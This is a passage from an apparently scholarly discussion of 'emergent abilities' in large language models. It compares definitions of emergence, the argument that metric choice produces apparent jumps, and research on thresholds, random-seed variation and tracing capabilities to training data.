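The main advantage of the scale-based definition is that it doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. Anyone with access to the models can give the same test to each size and see where scores rise above chance, without knowing what OpenAI's researchers expected in 2020 or how careful they were. The result also doesn't change as people get used to it. Flocking stopped being surprising as programmers became familiar with it, but three-digit addition is still absent from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and present in the largest.

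Testing smaller models can also refute a claim of this kind. For example, the claim that a capability emerges at 100 billion parameters in a certain family of models is wrong if a 10-billion-parameter model in that family scores well on the same test under the same conditions. There is no comparable test for whether a builder was really surprised.

Somebody still has to judge what counts as near chance. On three-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 0.9 per cent right, or 18 sums. Always answering 999, the most common total, would get about two right. So the model did better than blind guessing, even though its score looks flat on the plot. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that any formula for "near-random" would build in a subjective choice, so two of them sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They agreed on 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42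 only with PaLM, a later family of Google models. They published the full list so that others can dispute particular cases.

Small differences between tests can change whether a task is classed as emergent. "Modified arithmetic" is on the emergent list, while "simple arithmetic" is among the tasks that improve smoothly. BIG-bench's word unscrambling is classed as emergent, although Brown and colleagues report generally smooth improvement on their own five word-scrambling tasks. The label therefore applies to a particular test given in a particular way, not to a broad ability such as arithmetic or unscrambling words.

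### From "absent" to "cannot be predicted"

Wei and colleagues conclude that because smaller models lack emergent abilities, nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. Their definition seemed not to involve what anyone could predict, but this conclusion brings prediction back into it.

The inference works for one kind of predictor, someone who draws a simple curve through the scores of smaller models and extends it. Suppose they have tested models with training compute C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ and want to predict the score at a much larger C. If all the scores so far are near chance, the curve is flat and the forecast at C is also near chance. If the large model then does well, the forecast was wrong.

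Even this forecaster's success depends on which models they have tested. For three-digit addition, they could extend a straight line through the last two known scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale. If their largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, they would forecast about 1.4 per cent for the 175-billion-parameter model. If they have also tested the 13-billion-parameter model, they would forecast about 38 per cent. The true score was 80.4 per cent, so both forecasts are too low, but only the second would lead them to expect a model that can often add. A straight line is a crude method, and the second forecast rests on a single step between two models. Still, testing one more model, trained with about a fourteenth as much compute as the largest, would have removed much of the surprise.

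A forecaster could also look at scores on an easier task. By 6.7 billion parameters, GPT-3's score on two-digit addition had risen from 2 per cent to nearly 12, while its score on three-digit addition was still below 1. At 13 billion parameters, it could do more than half of the two-digit sums. Three-digit addition uses the same procedure with one more column, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to improve too, though without knowing exactly how much or when. The three-digit scores alone gave almost no reason to expect this.

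Wei and colleagues themselves found a third kind of evidence. For six BIG-bench tasks they classify as emergent, they measured both the score and the loss on the correct answers. In LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters, scores were close to chance, but the loss was already falling as the models grew. The models were giving the right answers higher probabilities, though not yet high enough to get the questions right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo build on this kind of observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the choice of metric creates the apparent jumps. Wei and colleagues say the falling loss doesn't indicate the scale at which scores will begin to rise. This limits how precise a forecast could be, but the falling loss would still have given a forecaster reason to doubt that scores would stay flat.

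Besides using test scores, a builder can search the training data for demonstrations of a skill or reason about the network's design. Wei and colleagues suggest, for example, that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a comparable number of layers. Such evidence is partial, and CSET describes the record of attempts to predict capabilities before further scaling as decidedly mixed. That record does not show that prediction is impossible, and the definition of emergence does not determine how well these methods will work.

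Stated carefully, the claim is therefore that someone who only extrapolates task scores from smaller models will miss emergent abilities. The plots support only this version, but the qualification is easy to lose. Wei and colleagues say in their introduction that some tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time", citing Ganguli and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a plain-language summary by two of the same researchers, describes scores that "unpredictably surge" before specifying that prediction here means extrapolation from smaller models.

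On this reading, the scale-based definition is closer to the foresight-based one than it looks, because both depend on a failed forecast. In the scale-based definition, a fixed procedure produces the forecast instead of a person. Others can therefore repeat the test, but passing it is weak evidence about what a well-informed builder could have foreseen.

### Present at every size, and still a surprise

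An ability can also surprise a model's builders without being emergent on the scale-based definition. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 374 analogy questions of the kind once used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each had five options, so guessing would earn 20 per cent. The smallest version scored 30.5 per cent and the largest 65.2, and scores rose fairly steadily between them. College applicants averaged 57 per cent. All eight versions beat guessing, so solving analogies is not an emergent ability of GPT-3 on the scale-based definition. A builder who had never thought of testing analogies could still have been astonished that a model trained to continue web pages did better than the average applicant.

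Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could act as simple recommendation systems with little effort and very little relevant training data, and that larger models did this better. They call the finding surprising, but they use it as an example of smooth improvement, in contrast to the abrupt jumps they describe elsewhere in the paper.

Wei and colleagues accept that their definition leaves out some impressive results. GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems on TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, but they say this is not necessarily emergent because the scores rise along a smooth, predictable curve. The definition is reasonable for studying how capabilities depend on scale, but less suitable for identifying dangerous skills that a builder might overlook, since a skill can improve smoothly for years without anybody testing for it.

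### The Word in Context case

Word in Context (WiC) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" means different things in "We picnicked on the bank" and "The bank raised its fees". The answer is either yes or no, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent on WiC, even with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, and none produced a strong result. This was odd because GPT-3 did respectably on most of the eight language tasks in the set that includes WiC. BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018 with further training on examples of these tasks, scored 69.6 per cent on WiC, but GPT-3 beat it on four of the eight.

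Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suggested that its design might be the cause. GPT-3 reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. BERT is bidirectional, which means it uses the text on both sides of a word, and some related models learn by repairing damaged text. Either feature might help with tasks that require looking back and forth between two sentences, so Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

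More scale did not seem to help at first. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs against GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³, also did no better than guessing. Google then trained PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3. Its 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3, and its 540-billion-parameter version used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times as much. Wei and colleagues report a significant jump between these two versions, which took the larger one above chance. Both trained on the same number of tokens, 780 billion, so comparing them is better evidence of the effect of size than comparing PaLM with GPT-3. Those two families also differ in training data and some details of design.

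Someone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have forecast failure, and someone who accepted the architectural explanation might have too. The result shows that a large enough left-to-right model can do this task, but Brown and colleagues may still have been right that a bidirectional model would help. BERT-Large had done much better than GPT-3 at a tiny fraction of its size, although it had the advantage of further training on the task. Models may be able to gain the same capability either through scale or through design and training.

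The case also shows that the scale-based label can change over time. In 2020, no version of GPT-3 could do WiC under few-shot prompting, so there was no larger model with an ability that smaller ones lacked. WiC became an emergent ability when Google trained PaLM, which could do it, although GPT-3 had not changed. Wei and colleagues therefore call tasks that no model can yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". They listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks, including finding checkmate in one move and solving sudoku.

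### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability first appears depends on the quality of the data, the design of the network and the training procedure. A threshold such as "13 billion parameters" is therefore not a fixed property of the task, and they expected later work to lower such thresholds.

A smaller model can have an ability that larger models lack. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports that on 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA performed near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion parameters performed above it, despite having fewer parameters and using less training compute than either. The paper suggests that PaLM may have benefited from its training data, which contained more multilingual text and computer code than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into separate digits. No one has tested these explanations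 by retraining the models with one difference at a time, which would be extremely expensive.

Following written instructions is another example. An early experiment found that training on tasks phrased as instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people rated above those of much larger models.

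The thresholds for arithmetic have fallen furthest. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2, further trained to break numbers into their digits, that did well on the four- and five-digit sums GPT-3 usually got wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), a model with 582 million parameters learned to add by training on its own worked answers to increasingly long sums. It eventually added 30-digit numbers with 88 per cent accuracy without writing out any steps. GPT-3, with 300 times as many parameters, was 9.3 per cent accurate on five-digit sums.

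These small models show that a model below the listed threshold can have the capability. They do not refute the original entries, because their builders trained them to add, whereas GPT-3 learned from general text and was given only a few examples in its prompt. A threshold holds for a given family of models, test and method of elicitation, so finding out whether a new small model can add requires testing it.

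The threshold also depends on whether scale means parameters or training compute. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used a similar amount of training compute, and both beat guessing on MMLU. Chinchilla greatly lowered the threshold in parameters but hardly changed it in compute. Since builders now train small models on far more text than they did in 2020, a threshold stated in parameters goes out of date faster than one stated in compute.

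### If nobody had built the small models

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects to defining emergence by model size. He imagines that people had only ever used models large enough to have all these abilities. Nobody could then identify an ability as emergent by comparing large models with small ones, yet the large models would have the same abilities, from the same causes. Havlík concludes that the definition describes how emergence looks on a graph but not what produces it.

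A defender of the definition can answer that it concerns what small models would do, whether or not anyone has built them. In Havlík's imagined world, three-digit addition would still be emergent, but people would lack the evidence. They could get it by training small models, which cost much less than large ones.

This answer is right as far as it goes, but counting models that nobody has built makes the one-sentence definition too broad. A network with ten parameters can't add, translate or solve analogies, so every capability worth testing is absent from some model and present in a larger one, and would be emergent if the definition were taken literally. Wei and colleagues avoid this by excluding abilities that improve smoothly, as they explained in a public discussion of the paper, quoted by Havlík. Whether an ability is emergent then depends on the shape of its curve. The shape matters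 to them because when a curve is flat and then rises, the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from the flat part.

In the same discussion, the commenter Joshua Kimrey asked how to tell an emergent ability from "simply a surprising model behaviour". Under the scale-based definition, the test is whether smaller models from the same family lack the ability, but outsiders can't always check this. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview includes no smaller versions of the model, so Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.6 at hacking could come from greater scale, better data or different training. The skill may or may not be emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues.

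## The argument that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

Under the scale-based definition, whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the shape of its performance curve, which depends partly on how researchers score the answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the scoring produced many of the published jumps. They use "emergent" for changes in a model's outputs that are both sharp and unpredictable as scale increases. They accept that GPT-3's arithmetic scores rise sharply, but argue that the models were improving steadily and that the jump appeared because the metric gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

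Earlier researchers had suspected that the choice of metric could make gradual improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and the BIG-bench team had seen loss improve smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and derived predictions they could check.

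### How steady improvement becomes a jump

Suppose a correct answer has K tokens, and the model's average loss on them is ℓ. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting a single token right is about exp(−ℓ). An exact-match metric gives 1 if all K tokens are right and 0 otherwise. If every token is equally hard, and getting one right has no bearing on the others, the probabilities multiply:

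score ≈ exp(−ℓ)^K = exp(−Kℓ)

The table works this out for three values of the loss.

| Loss per token (ℓ) | One token right | All of 5 right | All of 20 right | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 0.005% | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 37% | 1.0 |

The same model seems to go from fairly good to very good when scored on single tokens, but from almost never right to right more than a third of the time when scored on whole 20-token answers. The last column is close to token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance falls roughly in proportion to the error rate, however long the answer is.

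Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the jump look even sharper. A score of 0.005 per cent is about one right answer in 22,000, so a test with 2,000 questions will probably record zero, and the model will seem to have no ability. Builders also train few large models. If they train none between the models in the top and bottom rows, the plot goes straight from zero to 37 per cent.

Multiple-choice questions have one-token answers, so the formula can't explain jumps there. Schaeffer and colleagues point instead to the cut-off in the usual metric, which gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose four successive models give the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 40, 49, 51 and 60 per cent. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the grade changes only at the smallest step, from 49 to 51 per cent. The Brier score,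 which for a two-option question is the squared gap between the probability and 1, improves gradually from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if a large share of them cross the cut-off at about the same scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. The assumption can greatly affect the share of answers that are entirely right. If a model gets 82 per cent of tokens right in 20-token answers and its errors are independent, under 2 per cent of its answers are entirely right. If all its errors fell in the same 18 per cent of answers, the other 82 per cent would be entirely right.

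The argument also depends on ℓ, the loss on the answers to one task, falling smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws to support this, but those laws describe the average loss over all text, so researchers have to measure whether the loss on a given task falls smoothly.

### Rescoring GPT-3, surveying BIG-bench, and making jumps on purpose

The first experiment used GPT-3, because outsiders could query it. Schaeffer and colleagues had the four available sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. As model size increased, exact-match performance on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily.

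They then generated more test questions to measure very low scores accurately. Every model scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability to add, but weaker evidence about the jump itself. No model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was tested, and no choice of metric can show how performance changed within that 26-fold gap.

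Other companies' models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if a model really acquires an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric. To find possible jumps, they used an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, which appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

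The emergence score can miss clear jumps. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Dividing the range, 85, by the median step, 10, gives an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues used. The 92 per cent figure also needs to be compared with the share of tasks that use those metrics, because metrics that most tasks use would account for most claims of any kind. A more direct check by Schaeffer and colleagues avoids both problems. They took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

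Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, and the same networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

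The image experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, but not that this happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and say that nothing in their paper rules out real ones. They also warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-bench, a few combinations will look abrupt by chance.

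### A smooth curve drawn afterwards

Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with human-level skill across the board) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The paper's experiments do not support this, because all of them rescored existing models. Its "predictions" concern what rescoring would show, and "predictable" means that the points lie near a simple curve. Nobody used the curve to predict what a model would do before it was trained.

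To make such a forecast, a builder would have to think of the task, choose a smooth metric for it, extend the trend to the larger model, and convert the result into the score that matters. The formula turns a small error in the forecast loss into a large error in the score. Suppose the builder forecasts a loss of 0.10 per token on 20-token answers, which gives an exact-match score of about 14 per cent. If the forecast is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the true score could be anywhere from 5 to 37 per cent. With 100-token answers, an error of 0.05 changes the score by a factor of about 150. A builder can use a smooth metric to see that something is improving, but for long answers the forecast has to be extremely accurate to predict the score.

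In an online discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter asked which rescaling anybody would have picked without knowing the results. Test designers had chosen accuracy before the debate about emergence began, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance to explain jumps that others had already found. Another commenter replied that partial credit for near misses is an obvious idea, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score. The first commenter later asked what anyone had successfully predicted with those measures in the two and a half years since. The question is fair, because a metric chosen afterwards can make almost any rising curve straight.

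The same discussion separated two properties that Schaeffer and colleagues treat together, sharpness and unpredictability. If people learned that models would suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ FLOPs of training, that would be alarming, but they could prepare for it. It would be worse to learn that this would happen at some unknown level. Since a sharp change can be foreseen and a gradual one can be a surprise, showing that a curve is smooth does not settle whether the capability was emergent on the foresight-based definition.

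Wei accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his colleagues had not been able to predict that score from falling loss on six BIG-bench tasks. Builders have since tried to predict scores in two steps. For Llama 3, Meta predicted the loss on correct answers from training compute and then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

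### When all-or-nothing is the right standard

Wei's other reply is that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, the jump is real in the sense that matters to the user, even if something underlying it changed gradually.

This reply works better for some tasks than others. A nearly correct translation is often useful, while a program with one wrong character may not run. So whether the jump is real depends on the standard the task requires. The model in the bottom row of the table can give a correct 20-token answer a third of the time, a capability the model in the top row lacks.

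The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) takes a position between the two camps. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Measuring height instead makes the sudden change disappear. However, many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Success then requires getting every step right, and the chance of that rises much more sharply than the chance of getting any given step right.

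Barak agrees that a smooth measure may exist for each step. But people may not know what the steps are, especially before any person or model has solved the task. So even a builder who can predict a model's loss exactly may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

In an earlier experiment by Barak and others, a network had to learn whether a few digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s, without being told which digits mattered. Its error rate and loss both dropped abruptly during training, although its connections to the relevant digits had been strengthening gradually beforehand. The strength of those connections was a smooth measure of progress, but to use it a researcher had to know which digits were relevant, which was what the network was supposed to find out.

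### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

In the parity experiment, the loss itself dropped suddenly, though loss is a continuous metric. If the same happens in language models, the choice of metric cannot fully explain sudden abilities.

Wei and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence, of uneven strength. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, the translation score used for GPT-2, and the jumps stayed where they were. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is also a harsh metric. It multiplies the match scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer, which has no four-word run, can score zero. Wei and colleagues also point out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. This is evidence against the exp(−Kℓ) explanation, but not against the one based on the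 cut-off in multiple-choice grading.

The loss curves are better evidence. On the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, Wei and colleagues found an "elbow" in the loss at the scale where scores began to rise. On one of these, converting text from the phonetic alphabet, Wei describes a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in the smaller models and separated at the scale where accuracy rose. A falling loss on the right answer may therefore be weak evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

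Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and saved a copy of each after about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted each copy's scores on 12 benchmarks against its loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

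Scores improved from the beginning on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Two of the four, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, consist of exam questions with four options. The other two are a set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation. For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability the model gave to the right option, which has no cut-off. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold.

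The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not reflect any learning about the questions. For four options, the score adds up the squared errors on all of them. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75 on every question, so the score can halve without the model learning anything about the questions. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models never did better than 0.75. They suspect the smooth LaMDA curves have the same explanation. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as seems likely from the low values, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks they plotted.

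This is a strong reply to the Brier-score test, but it doesn't show a sudden leap. Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually once the loss passes the threshold. Their result shows that the flat stretch before the threshold remains when the metric changes, and that stretch is what misleads a forecaster who extends a trend. They did not test continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where scoring by exact match after several steps of working fits the formula. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other builders can't use it as a warning line.

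### One model, many possible runs

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the metric as the first thing to check. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump still appears under a different metric and prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

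Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide one such mechanism in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten versions of each size with different random starting values. One task was to recognize a repeating sequence and predict its next token. The probability the model gave to the right token stayed very small for much of the training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The answer is a single token and probability is a continuous metric, so neither part of the argument from metrics applies.

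The leap came when some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, became selective. These heads had spread their attention almost evenly, but after the leap some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into a copy of the model from before the leap, they recovered most of the improvement. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied from one starting point to another, and some of the smallest models never learned it. These were small models trained on very simple tasks, and the leap happened during training rather than between model sizes. The results show that a sudden internal change can occur, but not how many of the jumps on the BIG-bench list came from one.

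The variation between starting points also matters for forecasting. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

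They found the same split in a real language model. They overwrote part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, with random numbers and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required form, and another scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version always scored at least about as well as guessing.

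Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jump is real for any one model, while the probability of success changes gradually with scale. Suppose that probability rises from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent over three sizes. The average over hundreds of runs climbs steadily, but a builder who trains one model of each size will probably see failure followed by success, and another builder with the same plans could see success at a smaller size. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a very large model, so builders rarely see the gradual curve. A well-informed forecast for a size near the threshold would have to be a probability, and it would be hard to say whether a builder who gave a new capability a 30 per cent chance had foreseen it.

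This result is in some tension with the work on loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier findings that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance." Yet the overall losses of Zhao and colleagues' retrained models formed a single smooth cluster, while their performance on MMLU split in two. The rule may hold for large models and broad benchmarks but fail for a particular skill near the size at which models begin to learn it. Even where it holds, a builder can use it to infer what a new model can do only from an existing model with the same loss, so it cannot help with the first model to reach a given loss.

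## Definitions that leave prediction out

The definitions so far all depend on a failed or missing forecast, whether from a builder or a fixed procedure. Two others mention no forecast. The first counts a capability as emergent if the model did not learn it from anything in the training data. The second counts it as emergent if the system has reorganised so that a shorter, higher-level description is now enough to predict the system's behaviour. Both concern facts about the model and its data, so whether a capability is emergent should not depend on the observer.

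### Nothing in the data taught it

Rogers and Luccioni's Definition 3.5 counts a property as emergent when the model was given no "training data for that property". Their looser Definition 3.6 requires only that the developers were unaware of such data. To prove a case under Definition 3.5, a researcher would have to show that the training text contained nothing from which the model could have produced its answers. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no such proof in 2024, because much training data was secret and nobody had a method for tracing an output to its sources.

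Writing new test questions may not solve the problem because, as Rogers and Luccioni argue, a new question may closely resemble an old one. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmark's own training set, which is tiny compared with the text a language model is trained on. Some of that text may not be on the Web. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on what people sent to its models through its API, and thousands of researchers had been sending their hardest test cases.

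The definition is also unclear about what counts as training data "for" a property. GPT-3's training data probably didn't contain the answers to most of the three-digit addition problems it was tested on, but it surely contained other sums and explanations of how to carry a 1. Almost any correct sum is emergent if only the exact answer has to be missing, but almost nothing is if all related text has to be missing, because a model can learn something about language or numbers from nearly any text.

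### Learning the task from the prompt

A model might also learn a task from its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and few-shot prompting relies on it. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied 18 models and, according to Rogers and Luccioni's summary, traced the supposedly emergent abilities mostly to in-context learning.

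Lu and colleagues' argument depends on separating what a model can do alone from what it can do with help. They found that base models, which have only been through pre-training, generally could not solve complex tasks that required more than memory unless they were large and were given examples. Instruction-tuned models are harder to explain because, after further training on tasks phrased as instructions, they can often do a new task from a description alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that this further training leads to "implicit" in-context learning. They conclude, in a passage that Havlík quotes, that the abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

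Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), tested the explanation further in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They started from base versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and used a set of 37 tasks to produce 90 instruction-tuned models. They then compared these models' scores with those of the base models given worked examples in the prompt. The tests included tasks that were not in the instruction tuning, three BIG-bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues, and three tasks that were not on that list.

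Without examples in the prompt, the base version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored close to chance. With examples, base models tended to do well on the same tasks as their instruction-tuned versions, and the correlation was statistically significant. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pre-training data limit what both kinds of model can do, though they also say that models extrapolate from their data and do not merely recall it. The correlation is consistent with such a limit but does not establish it, because some tasks may be hard for both kinds of model for other reasons.

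Havlík objects that in-context learning is something the model does. Inside the network, an instruction, a worked example and a question are all patterns of activity in the input layer, so nothing there justifies crediting the result to the prompt rather than the model. The objection seems right, because the smallest version of GPT-3 was given the same 50 worked sums as the largest and could not add. The examples alone therefore do not explain the difference.

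The finding is still useful to forecasters. If in-context learning underlies much of the list, a builder who expects it to improve should expect many other scores to rise too. Predicting which ones is harder, because users can put examples of any task in a prompt.

### Tracing a capability to its text

If in-context learning explains the other abilities, the next question is whether the training data taught in-context learning. Researchers can now partly answer this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given document were given more or less weight in training. This avoids retraining the model for each document.

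Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied the method to induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B the next time A appears. They studied four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the part of training in which these heads form. The most influential text was highly repetitive and included LaTeX (typesetting code for scientific papers), XML files, database records and strings of repeated nonsense.

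They then retrained the models to check. Removing the most influential text, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads, while repeating it made them form sooner. Removing or repeating randomly chosen text had neither effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all these runs, and they still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues had a model ignore a random 95 per cent of the text. They conclude that the heads depend on the training text in general, and that the repetitive documents mainly affect how fast the heads form.

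In-context learning therefore seems not to be emergent under Definition 3.5, at least in these small models. But a model can learn a capability from data that contains nothing resembling it, and a builder looking for text that demonstrates learning from examples is unlikely to have started with XML files.

Mathematical reasoning gives a similar result. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the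 mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

Many of the influential documents for the mathematical questions showed a method rather than the answer, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the models' answer to one question about slopes tended to have a similar influence on their answers to others with different numbers. So the training data included the procedure, and the models were not simply retrieving answers. Whether this ability is emergent under Definition 3.5 depends on whether "training data for that property" means data showing the answer or data showing the method.

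Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take roughly as much computation as training the model. Searching for exact matches takes far less. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in under five seconds on average. In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the working, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the data.

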